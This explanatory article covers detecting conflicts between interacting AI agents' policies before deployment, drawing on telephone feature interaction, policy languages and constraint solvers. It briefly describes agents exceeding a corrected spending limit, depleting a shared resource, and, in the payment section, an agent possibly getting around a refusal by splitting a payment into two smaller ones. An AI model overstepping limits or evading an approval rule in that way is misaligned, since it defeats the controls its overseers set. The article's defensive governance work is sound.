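# Checking the policies of interacting AI agents for conflicts before deployment

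## How agents that are sound alone can fail together

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts towards a goal. Most new agents are built on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and organisations use them for jobs such as answering customers, booking travel or writing code. These agents usually work on files, budgets, calendars and markets that other agents also change, so what one agent does next depends partly on what the others have just done. Checking the agents' policies for conflicts before deployment means examining those policies together to find out whether the agents could contradict one another, use up something they share, or keep reacting to each other without settling.

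Testing each agent alone cannot show whether the agents will fail together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) stress that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system. They describe an agent as a loop in which the language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. Two such loops become one system as soon as any channel connects them, such as a message or a file that both can edit.

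The word "policy" covers three things here: the permissions and duties an owner gives an agent, the ordinary-language instructions that the model has to interpret, and the agent's decision behaviour, such as how it actually responds to a supplier's offer. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a procurement agent bargains over server hardware, and its permissions include a spending limit of $20,000. Partway through the bargaining, the owner realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. The agent looked up its limit only once, on the first day, so it closes a deal above $10,000, even though anyone inspecting the permissions at that point would have found them correct.

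A program can analyse permissions and duties directly if someone has written them in a standard form, called a declaration. It can analyse a text instruction only after someone has translated it into such a form, and it can analyse behaviour only by monitoring the agent as it runs.

### The faults a check looks for

A rule conflict occurs when no course of action satisfies all the declared rules. For example, one warehouse agent must keep the loading door locked after six, and another must open it for every delivery. Both can follow their rules until a delivery arrives after six, when one of them must break its rule.

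Rules can also leave a case uncovered. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent without a departure airport or a cabin class, and no rule requires the booking agent to stop and ask. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Many conventional programs would have stopped with an error at the empty field, but an agent that runs on a language model may fill it with a plausible guess, which makes the gap harder to notice.

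In an indirect conflict, agents clash because their actions affect the same quantity or resource, even though their rules do not contradict each other. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a house with separate controllers for the heater, the ceiling fan and the windows. Each works as its designer intended, but the warm air drifts past the fan and out of the window. Reid and colleagues describe a digital version in which agents share a daily pool of credits for calls to a software service. No agent has a reason to limit its use, so the pool runs out before the reset, and even the agents that used little have to stop.

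In a deadlock, each agent waits for another to act first. If a buyer's agent pays only on delivery and the supplier's agent ships only after payment, the order is never completed.

In endless oscillation, the agents never settle into a stable state. Reid and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which many buyer agents always switch to the cheapest energy supplier. When one supplier lowers its price slightly, all the buyers switch to it. It raises its price in response to the demand, the buyers leave for the next-cheapest supplier, and that supplier does the same. The closest real event they cite is the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly took about $1 trillion off US share values. The algorithms implicated in it were trading programs without language models.

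Agents may also settle into one of several possible states, depending on chance, where the designers intended only one. Kästner and colleagues show this with two plugins for blogging software. One looks for the code "[:weather:]" and the other for the characters ":]", which match the end of that code. Whether the page comes out as intended or mangled depends on which plugin runs first.

A checker can find a rule conflict or an uncovered case by examining one situation at a time. To find deadlock, oscillation or outcomes that depend on the order in which the agents act, it has to follow the agents through sequences of moves, which is usually much more work.

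### Feature interaction in telephone networks

Telephone engineers studied these faults long before anyone built agents on language models. Computer-controlled exchanges, which appeared in the 1960s, let telephone companies sell optional features on top of the basic call. As companies added more features, those built by different teams began to interfere with one another. In the 1980s and 1990s, this problem became a research field called feature interaction, with its own workshops from 1992. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines a feature as an increment of functionality, and an interaction as any way in which features modify or influence another feature in defining what the whole system does.

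The standard example is a busy phone line. Bob subscribes to call waiting, which sounds a tone during a conversation and lets him switch to a second caller. He also subscribes to call forwarding on busy, which redirects calls to another user when his line is engaged. ETSI's *Integrated Services Digital Network (ISDN); Call Forwarding Busy (CFB) supplementary service* (2001), a European standard, describes this second feature. Suppose Carol rings while Bob is talking to Alice. Call waiting requires the network to sound the tone on Bob's line, but call forwarding requires it to send Carol's call elsewhere, and it cannot do both with one call. The team behind each feature could have tested it thoroughly and found no fault, because the conflict arises only when both features are on.

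Someone has to decide how to resolve the conflict. Zave considers a scheme in which every busy-line feature has an action, a condition and a priority, and the network performs only the enabled action with the highest priority. This removes the contradiction, but the losing feature no longer behaves as described. Another solution is to redefine "busy" so that Bob's line counts as busy only when a second caller is already waiting. Both solutions appear in one exchange manual, *Call Waiting/Internal Call Waiting*. If an analogue telephone has both features and one call is already waiting, the exchange forwards the next call to the operator, but it does not do this for a proprietary telephone with a call-waiting key. The conflict has also outlasted the old exchanges. *Why Inbound calls do not follow forwarding rules*, a support page for 8x8's business telephone service, advises making sure that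 call waiting is off.

The European standard handles such interactions case by case. It has seventeen headings for services or families of services that may interact with call forwarding, and it excludes interactions with unlisted services from its scope. Lists like this are hard to keep complete. Twenty optional features form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more.

Even a complete list would not show which interactions are faults. Zave insists that some interactions are useful, and that the line between good and bad is often subjective. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk for the day, Alice's calls should follow him there. But if Alice is only borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday, and Carol is Bob's secretary, Alice's calls go to Carol when they should reach Alice.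 The forwarding rules are identical, so a checker can detect that they interact, but it needs a separate statement of what people want to determine whether the result is a fault.

Zave also describes a failure caused by timing. A feature named Call ASAP waits until two people's phones are free, then tries to connect them. If that fails, it sets a timer and tries again. When Alice and Bob each activate it to reach the other, both copies act at about the same time once the phones are free, and neither manages to call both people. Both copies then retry together and fail again, even though the phones are free between attempts.

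The kinds of fault found in telephone systems carry over to AI agents, but telephone engineers could at least in principle write down what each feature should do in every case. Kästner and colleagues point out that a machine-learned component has no such specification, and that its developers expect some wrong outputs and measure how often they occur. They describe tests on a system that captions photographs with three models in sequence. When researchers corrected the first model's list of objects for a picture of a teddy bear, the final caption got worse and mentioned a person who had not been detected. If correcting one component can make the final output worse, good scores for individual components are weak evidence about the whole system.

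### Static checks, joint trials and runtime safeguards

A static check analyses the declarations without running the agents. In an early example, *Feature Interaction Detection using Backward Reasoning with LOTOS* (1995), Stepien and Logrippo specified telephone features in LOTOS, a formal specification language, and used a tool that helps an analyst reason backwards through a feature's behaviour. They applied it to three-way calling and call waiting. Static checks are useful because they can cover rare combinations that no tester would think to stage. They can find rule conflicts and uncovered cases, and also deadlock and oscillation if the declarations describe how agents react to one another.

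A pre-deployment check finds an indirect conflict only when somebody has declared the shared quantity. If three agents each declare a ceiling of 400 credits a day and the pool holds 1,000, adding the ceilings shows that the agents can exhaust it. The conflict between the heater and the window is harder to detect. Kästner and colleagues note that a full account of how each device affects the room would need the physics of moving air and the layout of the house, which they consider unrealistic in practice.

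A joint trial runs the real agents, or stand-ins for them, together in a closed environment. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and a narrow range of actions, then adding complexity and introducing delayed replies, corrupted messages and contradictory results. Such a trial can expose behaviour that does not appear in any declaration. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models drew on a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models quickly depleted the resource in most rounds, though a sustainable strategy was available. Trials cover only a sample of what could happen. The number of joint states multiplies with every added agent, and two runs from the same starting point can end differently, so testers must repeat each run many times and will still miss some cases.

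A runtime safeguard is software outside the agents that watches or limits them while they work. One of the simplest is ETSI's limit of five diversions per call, which ends any forwarding loop whatever its cause but does not determine where the call should have gone. A fresh permission check at the moment of purchase would have stopped the procurement agent's deal. For oscillating markets, Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays between decision and transaction, and circuit breakers that pause trading when too many agents move at once. Such safeguards can catch faults that nobody foresaw, but a circuit breaker trips only after the trouble has begun, and a delay also slows harmless transactions.

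A system can also stop a conflict but resolve it badly. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) consider a drone whose battery falls below 10 per cent while it is carrying a donor organ. The landing feature commands it to land, and the delivery feature commands it to keep going. A priority list would land the drone and might lose the organ. Their method instead temporarily relaxes one or both requirements, for instance by flying more slowly and lowering the landing threshold to 8 per cent. They report that this worked in simulated flights but increased the risk of the battery running out. Somebody still has to decide before deployment how far each requirement can be relaxed.

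### What a checker can see in three settings

Which of these methods to use depends heavily on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two agents share when they interact.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Its checker can read all the declarations and text instructions, assemble the whole system in a closed environment, and change whatever is wrong. Firms that the Gradient Institute consulted in 2026 had many agents but rarely connected them by design. The agents interacted, if at all, through shared documents, calendars and code. Indirect conflict is therefore a likelier first problem than open contradiction, and shared resources are a sensible first thing to declare. Singular governance can also end without notice, for example when a customer sends their own agent to a service built for human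 visitors.

In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as in a marketplace. Each can fully inspect its own agents but cannot see the design or internal state of the others' agents unless the agreement requires disclosure. Agents that share a message format can still misunderstand each other. In an illustration by Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent hold the same record, with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. A static check that compares only the fields would pass this order, so the participants also have to agree on what the fields mean.

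Organisations can also agree to run joint trials in a shared test environment. If they don't, an organisation can build imitations of its counterparties and test against those, but the results are only as good as its guesses about how the others work. Sometimes information is withheld deliberately, and Reid and colleagues want the trigger points of circuit breakers on shared resources hidden from participants so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. A participant's own check must then treat those points as unknown.

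Open environments have no common authority. A checker sees its own organisation's agents and whatever outside parties choose to reveal, and may not know whether the other party is an agent. It can still check whether its own agent stays within its limits whatever the others do. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile, restricting what an agent can do, and capping its spending and rate of action while it runs. Test results also go out of date quickly in these environments. Reid and colleagues describe a reservation agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of other booking agents but, six months later, competes with dozens for the same scarce slots.

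## Writing the policies in a form a program can read

Some checks need more detail in a declaration than others. To find rule conflicts and uncovered cases, a checker needs each rule to state who acts, what they do, what they do it to, under which conditions, and whether the action is permitted, banned or required. A rule that requires an action also needs a deadline, because an agent that keeps putting off a job with no deadline never breaks the rule. The declaration must also state what happens when no rule applies, since some systems then allow the action and others refuse it.

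To find indirect conflicts, the checker also needs the size of each shared resource and the amount that each action uses up or gives back. A check for convergence needs more again. Convergence is the guarantee that the agents reach one joint state and stay there, where the joint state is the current choices of all the agents together with whatever they share. To test for it, the checker needs a description of how each agent behaves:

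- What the agent reads. One agent can set off another only by changing something that the other reads.
- What it changes, and by how much.
- How it reacts, meaning which action follows each possible reading.
- How fast it acts, including any delay before the effect shows. If a server takes five minutes to start, an agent that checks every minute may order five servers before the first is running.
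- What it remembers. An agent that waits ten minutes after each change can respond differently to two identical readings, so the checker has to track the waiting time as part of the joint state.

### Two agents for one pool of servers

Suppose a company runs its website on a pool of rented servers. A cost agent removes a server when utilisation, the share of the pool's capacity in use, is below 0.65. A speed agent adds a server when utilisation is above 0.55, so that pages load quickly. Short declarations for the two could look like this:

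```
agent:      cost agent
may:        remove a server from the website pool
may not:    add a server to it
reads:      utilisation (work arriving / capacity of running servers)
changes:    number of running servers, by -1
reacts:     below 0.65, remove one server; otherwise do nothing
speed:      looks once a minute; each change is complete by the next look
remembers:  nothing

agent:      speed agent
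may:        add a server to the website pool
may not:    remove a server from it
reads:      utilisation (work arriving / capacity of running servers)
changes:    number of running servers, by +1
reacts:     above 0.55, add one server; otherwise do nothing
speed:      looks once a minute; each change is complete by the next look
remembers:  nothing
```

The "may" and "may not" lines are rules, and the five lines below them describe behaviour. The rules do not contradict each other, because each agent can obey its own rules no matter what the other does. Whether the agents settle depends on the behaviour lines, which a later section covers.

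These declarations describe agents that act predictably at fixed thresholds. If the cost agent runs on a language model and its only instruction is to keep the hosting bill low, its owner has no single threshold to write down. The owner could instead declare a range, such as always removing a server below 0.50, never removing one above 0.70, and possibly doing either in between. A checker can use this range, but it has to follow both possibilities between those values. The range is also only as reliable as the tests used to set it.

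### What the existing formats can express

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) defines one of the fullest recent formats, a file that accompanies an agent and states what it must and must not do. The format is written in JSON Schema, a common way of specifying which entries a structured text file must contain. Each rule names a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect, which is to allow, deny or escalate the action. A separate section lists duties, such as notifications and consent checks. Any exception must state who approved it, the justification and a time limit.

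A validator then checks the card's form, for example that the card does not expire before it takes effect and that the owner keeps logs for at least as long as the interval between reviews. However, the published schema treats the subject, action, resource and condition as free text, so the validator can confirm that a rule has a condition but cannot interpret it. If one card refers to "web pool" and another to "front-end servers", the validator cannot detect that both mean the same machines.

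Conditions are easier to analyse in Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May for software that approves or blocks an agent's actions. Each rule tests one field against one value with one of nine operators, such as "equals" or "less than". A rule can allow the action, deny it, or allow it and log it for review. The format has no way to state a duty, and the specification leaves policies for coordinating several agents to a future document.

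A single test per rule is a tight restriction. The cost agent's permission involves two, because the action must be a removal and utilisation must be below 0.65. The author has to combine them through the order of the rules, since the engine starts with the highest priority and applies the first rule that matches:

```
rules:
  - name: removals-only
    condition: {field: tool_name, operator: ne, value: remove_server}
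    action: deny
    priority: 200
  - name: when-idle
    condition: {field: utilisation, operator: lt, value: 0.65}
    action: allow
    priority: 100
defaults:
  action: deny
```

A policy that denies everything at 0.65 or above and then allows removals would behave differently from the version above if the utilisation reading failed to arrive. The specification treats a test on a missing field as false, so the denial would not apply and the agent could remove servers without knowing how busy they were. The version above refuses the removal when the reading is missing. Its last line is also needed, because the engine allows any action that no rule covers unless the author changes that default.

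When none of its own rules match, the Agent OS engine can fall back on policies written in Cedar or Rego, two established languages for authorisation (deciding whether a particular user or program may do a particular thing). Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that these languages cover only permissions and bans. Neither has a construct for a duty, such as requiring an officer who reads a regulated dataset to log the access within 60 seconds. The policy writer has to write a separate rule that looks for the log entry and link it to the access rule by hand. This criticism comes from the designers of a rival system, and the workaround they describe shows that a policy writer can approximate a duty in Cedar or Rego. However, a checker would find two permission rules with nothing to mark them as a duty.

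Their prototype, AgenticRei, has separate constructs for permissions, bans, duties and dispensations, which release an agent from a duty. In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must then notify the chief information security officer. The software around the agent allows the installation, returns the duty to the agent along with the result, and starts a timer. If the agent misses the deadline, the software raises an alarm. The software can block a forbidden action, but it has to rely on the agent to carry out a duty. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, distinguishes more generally between making a violation impossible and detecting and punishing it.

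AgenticRei also lets authors write rules about classes of things. For example, a hospital can ban agents from reading protected health information. The ban covers a paediatric oncology record because a separate vocabulary file classifies such records as health records, and health records as protected. In a format without classes, the author would have to list every type of record and update the list whenever the hospital added one.

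Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo published AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, in 2008. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) extended it with penalties for breaking rules. AOPL statements are close to logic. For example, a self-driving car's duty to stop for pedestrians at location L becomes "obl(stop(L)) if pedestrians_are_crossing(L)". A policy author can mark a rule as holding "normally", so that it allows exceptions, and can state which of two such rules takes precedence.

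AOPL also relies on a companion model of the world, written in an action language. The model defines when each action is possible and what it changes, directly and indirectly. A program can use it to compute every possible state of the world and every transition between those states. The other formats describe actions mainly by name, so a checker cannot infer from them that removing a server raises the utilisation of the remaining servers.

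The newest proposal, *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), defines how permissions combine along a chain of agents that hand work to one another. Suppose an audit agent may read invoices and query the accounts database, and has 40 credits left to spend. It calls a specialist agent that may query the database and send emails, and has 100 credits. For that task, the specialist may only query the database, because that is the only tool both agents may use, and it may spend at most 40 credits. It also works under the stricter of the two agents' security profiles and inherits any requirement for human approval.

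The algebra is meant to stop an agent from gaining authority by delegating. In the evaluation by Tripathi and colleagues, the software intervened in 94.8 per cent of events that violated policy, and the agents completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. But the algebra is of little use for the two server agents, because neither calls the other and so there is no chain along which to combine their permissions.

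| Format | Permissions and bans | Duties | What actions change | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Cards | Yes, plus escalation | Yes | No | Only through duties |
| Cedar and Rego | Yes | No built-in form | No built-in form | No built-in form |
| Agent OS | Yes, plus logging | No | No | No |
| AgenticRei | Yes | Yes, with dispensations | Not in the published examples | Only through duties |
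| AOPL | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, including duties to abstain | Yes, in the companion model | Through separate behaviour modes |
| Policy algebra | Yes, combined along a chain of calls | Approvals, records and saved output | Mainly spending and saved output | No |

### What an agent may do and what it will do

Most of these formats specify what an agent may do, but not what it will do. The Agent OS document above permits the cost agent to remove servers below 0.65, but an agent that waits until 0.40, or never removes a server, also complies. A checker with only this document has to assume that the agent could make any permitted move at any time. It can still look for contradictions and test fixed limits, but it usually cannot establish convergence, because the permitted sequences normally include one in which the agents add and remove servers forever.

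Tight permissions can be enough if software outside the agents enforces them. Suppose the cost agent may remove a server only when utilisation is below 0.50, and the speed agent may add one only when it is above 0.70. In a pool of ten servers with a steady load, removing one at just under 0.50 raises utilisation to about 0.56 at most, which is too low for the speed agent to add one. Adding one at just over 0.70 lowers utilisation to about 0.64, which is too high for the cost agent to remove one. The agents cannot undo each other's work, whatever their reasons for acting. A permission can therefore support a check for convergence, but only if its author chose the limits with the other agent in mind.

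Duties come closer to describing behaviour. In AOPL, the cost agent's reaction could become "obl(remove_server) if utilisation_below_65", and the companion model would describe the effect on the pool. If the agent obeys, a checker can determine what it reads, what it changes and how it reacts. The statement doesn't specify how often the agent checks utilisation, although the author could add memory to the model as another property of the world. Turning a habit into a duty also means that an agent would break a rule by keeping a spare server running ahead of a big sale, even though it had good reason to.

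Work on AOPL also shows that the rules alone are a poor guide to how an agent will behave. Tummala and Inclezan build on three behaviour modes that Harders and Inclezan introduced in 2023 to govern how an agent chooses among plans. Agents in Safe and Normal mode never break a rule, but Safe mode favours actions that the rules explicitly permit, while Normal mode favours short plans. An agent in Risky mode takes the shortest plan regardless of the rules.

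On a simplified city map, a Risky agent treats several routes as equally good because they have the same number of steps. On one of them, it passes a crossing without stopping for the pedestrians there, and on another it enters a closed street and then exceeds the speed limit by 20 miles per hour. A Safe or Normal agent with the same map and rules would reject both. Tummala and Inclezan's penalties give the agent a reason to prefer the less serious violation when no lawful route exists.

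To predict what such an agent will do, a checker needs the rules, the model of the world and the mode. The checker can rely on the declared mode for these agents because it is part of the program that selects their plans. For an agent that runs on a language model, a declared mode would be a claim about its behaviour that someone would have to test. Internet operators had an easier task with the routing language RPSL, covered later, because routers choose among routes by fixed procedures.

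### Translating ordinary language into rules

Few organisations write their policies in any of these formats, but a language model can turn handbooks, contracts and instructions written in ordinary language into rules. *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for groups of agents that does this before the agents start work. A language model, GPT-4o in the paper's tests, splits the policy book into single statements. For each statement, it defines the facts the statement depends on, each either true or false, and writes a logical rule that connects them.

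For example, the policy "Do not publish sensitive info" produces two facts: that the information is sensitive, and that the action publishes it. The rule is that the two must not both be true. If an agent tries to publish a secret access key to a public code repository, both facts are true and the guard blocks the action. The guard also prepares an index that links each kind of action to the facts it must check, so it does not have to evaluate every fact at every step.

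It is harder to say how far to trust the translation. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful agent tasks with harmless counterparts, the guard applied rules translated from Reddit's policies for its users. It caught 85.2 per cent of the unsafe cases and wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of the safe ones. These results do not show how often the translation was right, because the guard might miss a case either through a bad translation or by misjudging the facts when applying a good rule. Yang and colleagues warn that ambiguous wording or a missing fact can produce rules that do not match what the policy's author intended.

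A stronger model than GPT-4o might make fewer mistakes, but it could not recover information missing from the text. An instruction such as "keep hosting costs down without slowing the site" contains no threshold, so a model that translated it into "remove a server below 0.65" would have invented the number. Precise rules can also contain vague terms. In QuadSentinel, a language model classifies information as sensitive or not during operation. A static check can test how the rule on publishing combines with other rules, but it cannot determine which documents the rule will cover.

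Somebody therefore has to review the translation. Yang and colleagues let experts inspect and refine the rules before deployment, but don't require it. They also point to nl2spec, a 2023 tool that translates text into logic interactively, with the user correcting the result. For a check before deployment, review should be compulsory, because a checker given mistranslated rules tests those rules instead of the actual policies.

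It is not obvious who should review a policy written in logic. The people who wrote the original policy know its purpose but may not be able to read logic, and the engineers who can read it may not know which exceptions the policy's writers intended. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms in which the product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance department owns the policy, so no team can later reconstruct who authorised an action.

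The people who wrote the policy can check the rules by judging concrete cases, such as whether an agent may post an access key to a private repository, and comparing their answers with what the rules produce. Their approval should then apply only to the version they checked. Policy Cards carry version numbers for this reason, and AgenticRei stores a fingerprint of the loaded rules with every decision.

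### Shared format and shared meaning

Two organisations can carefully approve their own declarations and still misunderstand each other. In the coffee order described earlier, the two agents interpreted the units and dates in the same record differently, and neither had any sign that something was wrong. Reid and colleagues note that the same can happen with fields such as "deadline" or "authorised", even when a marketplace rejects messages that do not fit a common format. They add that an attacker could exploit these differences.

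Some of this is easy to fix. Writing dates with the year first and the month second makes clear which number is the month, and a separate field for the unit distinguishes bags from crates. "Authorised" is harder, because to one company it may mean that a manager has approved the order, and to another that the buyer's credit is good. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agreement between the organisations define such terms and say whose interpretation prevails in a dispute. A vocabulary file like AgenticRei's could hold the definitions in a form a program can read, but every participant would have to adopt the same file.

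The problem also arises inside a single company. Suppose the pool contains ten servers, two of which are still starting, and the incoming work would fill six. The cost agent divides by all ten and calculates a utilisation of 0.60. The speed agent divides by the eight that are running and gets 0.75. A checker that compared their thresholds would be comparing two different quantities that are both called utilisation, so the declarations above specify how each agent calculates it.

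### The state of official standards

No common standard for agent declarations was in sight by late October 2026. Some general standards meet part of this need. Joshi and colleagues mention the World Wide Web Consortium's Open Digital Rights Language, which can express a duty but does not specify how to enforce or track it. Official work on standards for agents is at an early stage in the United States. The national standards institute, NIST, warns that innovators may face a fragmented ecosystem unless people have confidence in agents and agents can work together. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme to address this in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity.

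NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on agent identity that month and received more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, as saying that standards are normally much more mature by the time such work begins. He said the community is divided over whether standards for agents should be evolutionary or revolutionary, with more people favouring evolutionary ones.

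In August, NIST published a post about existing technologies that could help. A Japanese account of it, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, lists AuthZEN, a standard way for software to request a decision from an external policy engine. AuthZEN would let products from different vendors send these requests in the same format, but it does not prescribe a language for the rules the engine applies. The post also describes an approach in which people approve in advance a "flight plan" that limits what an agent may do.

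The most recent step is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, which sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for every agent to have its own identity, for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for records that an agent cannot alter. They also keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. This separation is sensible for security, because a malicious message that changes an agent's decisions does not change its permissions. But it focuses the official effort on permissions, which existing formats already express, and leaves out the description of behaviour that a check for convergence needs. NIST acknowledges that current standards do not meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations followed by a practice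 guide.

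## Checking the declared rules for contradictions

To find contradictions in a set of declarations, a checker first groups the rules that apply to the same agent, action and object. It then finds pairs with opposing effects, such as a permission and a ban, and tests whether the conditions of both can hold at once. It does this with a constraint solver, a program that takes conditions on unknown quantities and either returns values that satisfy them all or proves that no such values exist.

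As with the server pool earlier, the collecting step fails if two declarations use different names for the same thing, and the solver cannot correct the mismatch.

### A conflict between two payment rules

Suppose a company's payment agent works under two rules from different departments. Rule A permits payments of up to $20,000 to approved suppliers. Rule B forbids payments above $10,000 without human approval. To test whether both can apply to the same payment, the checker gives the solver all their conditions together:

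```
supplier is approved           (rule A)
amount <= 20,000               (rule A)
amount > 10,000                (rule B)
human approval is missing      (rule B)
```

The solver might return a payment of $15,000 to an approved supplier without human approval. It could also return any other amount above $10,000 and up to $20,000. The two departments can discuss a concrete case like this without reading formal logic.

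They might decide that rule A should permit up to $10,000 on its own and up to $20,000 with human approval. When the checker reruns the test, the solver now reports that no payment satisfies all the conditions. This result covers every possible amount, including those no tester would have thought to try, but it applies only to the facts the declarations mention.

The solver can also find uncovered cases by searching for a payment to which neither rule applies. With the original rules, it could find an $8,000 payment to a supplier who is not on the approved list. It could also find a more surprising case, a $25,000 payment with human approval. Rule B does not forbid that payment once a manager has approved it, but rule A does not permit it either, so the agent would still lack permission.

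The checker can also test whether one rule's condition lies entirely inside another's. The solver searches for a case in which the narrower rule applies and the broader one does not. If it finds none, the broader rule covers every case the narrower one does. For home automation, *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) describes a "shadow conflict" when two rules control the same device and one rule's triggering condition contains the other's, and an "execution conflict" when the actions are also contrary. Containment can leave a rule with no effect, and the rule's author may not find out until someone complains. For example, a rule that permits payments of up to $5,000 to new suppliers never applies if another rule forbids all payments to new suppliers and bans take precedence.

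### Adding a duty to pay

The agent can obey rules A and B together by not paying, because nobody has to use a permission. The contradiction is a problem for the software that enforces the rules, because rule A is a reason to allow the payment and rule B is a reason to block it. A duty to pay would remove the agent's option of complying by not paying. Suppose rule C requires the agent to pay every approved supplier within 24 hours of receiving the invoice. If an approved supplier sends an invoice for $15,000 and nobody approves the payment in that time, the agent breaks rule B by paying and rule C by waiting.

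Tummala and Inclezan use the term "modality conflict" for rules that require an action but do not permit it. In AOPL, the policy language they extended, permissions and duties have no fixed logical relationship. A policy can therefore contain a modality conflict without being formally inconsistent, so a checker has to search for these conflicts explicitly.

The deadline also changes what the solver has to search for. Let *d* be the number of hours from the invoice's arrival to the payment, and *h* the number of hours from its arrival to the human approval. Rule C requires *d* ≤ 24. For amounts above $10,000, rule B requires *d* ≥ *h*. The agent can choose *d* but not *h*, so it can obey both rules only if *h* ≤ 24. The checker therefore has the solver search for an amount above $10,000 and an approval that takes more than 24 hours. The solver might return a $15,000 invoice that arrives at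 6 p.m. on Friday and a manager who approves it at 10 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. The agent would then break rule B by paying within 24 hours and rule C by paying later.

If nobody has declared how long approvals take, the solver can make *h* arbitrarily large and will always find a conflict. The warning is correct even if the company's managers usually answer within an hour, because no rule obliges them to.

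Many systems handle such cases by giving bans priority. The enforcement software would block the payment on Friday evening and log a correct refusal. By Saturday evening the payment would be late, and if the policy format cannot express duties, the log would not show that a rule had been broken. An agent that runs on a language model might also try to get around the refusal, for example by making two payments of $7,500, neither of which needs approval under rule B.

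Letting bans override duties is still a reasonable default while agents are running, since a late payment is usually easier to fix than a wrong one, but it leaves the conflict in the rules. The company could remove the conflict by starting the 24 hours at approval, though suppliers might then wait indefinitely. It could instead require managers to answer within 12 hours, which software can encourage but not guarantee. Or it could release the agent from the duty while approval is pending, using something like AgenticRei's dispensations. The checker should run again after any of these changes.

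### Deciding which rule wins

Policy languages differ in how they resolve a conflict between a permission and a ban. In Cedar, a single ban that applies overrides any number of permissions, regardless of their order. The outcome is easy to predict because nobody can allow a forbidden action by adding a permission. But every exception has to be written into the ban itself, so its author needs to know all the exceptions or let other departments edit the ban.

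Open Policy Agent, the engine that runs policies written in Rego, has no built-in precedence between "allow" and "deny". The policy's author chooses those names and writes how they combine. A common choice is to let a request through if at least one rule allows it and none denies it. The order in which the engine loads the rules does not affect the outcome, and the engine reports an error if two rules give different values to what should be a single result.

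Microsoft's Agent OS engine ranks its rules by priority number, so their order matters. Joshi and colleagues object to both evaluation order and numeric priorities because they think neither carries any meaning. The numbers don't show why a rule with priority 200 should outrank one with priority 100, and someone who later adds a rule at 150 can change the outcome without noticing the other two.

AgenticRei instead uses explicit statements that one named rule outranks another. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, an organisation forbids its agents to export regulated datasets. Another rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from the compliance authority named in the policy, and a separate statement ranks this permission above the ban. An agent with a credential from a different issuer is still refused. Because the ranking is a separate object, a higher authority can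 make rules about it. However, policy writers have to rank each clashing pair, and a checker should make sure that the rankings do not form a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

In AOPL, a strict rule overrides a conflicting rule that holds only "normally". If two "normally" rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, the policy has two consistent readings, one that permits the action and one that does not. A checker can therefore count the readings for each situation. No readings means that strict rules contradict each other, one means that the policy is clear, and two or more mean that it is ambiguous. Tummala and Inclezan think ambiguity is usually a flaw in the policy, and their planning method assumes that someone has already removed it.

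A different approach is to report the clash without choosing a winner. Four-valued logic, which the philosopher Nuel Belnap set out in 1977, adds "both" and "neither" to the usual "true" and "false". A checker that applies this idea to permissions records separately whether any rule permits a payment and whether any rule forbids it. With rules A and B, and no human approval in any of the cases, the results look like this:

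| Payment | Does a rule permit it? | Does a rule forbid it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 to an approved supplier | Yes | No | Permitted |
| $12,000 to an unapproved supplier | No | Yes | Forbidden |
| $15,000 to an approved supplier | Yes | Yes | Both |
| $8,000 to an unapproved supplier | No | No | Neither |

Cedar would refuse the last three payments, because it lets bans override permissions and refuses anything that no rule permits. Someone who saw only the refusals could not tell a deliberate ban from a contradiction or a gap in the rules.

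The facts a rule depends on can also conflict. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (Yang, Wu and Ji, 2026) defines a format for checking designs against technical standards. The format applies the four values to evidence, and treats duties and bans separately as the output of rules. In the payment example, an email might show that a manager approved the invoice while the accounts system shows a rejection. An ordinary checker must accept one record and ignore the other. The four-valued format gives the approval the value "both" and marks any rule that depends on it as contested, so a reviewer can see that the records disagree even when the rules don't conflict.

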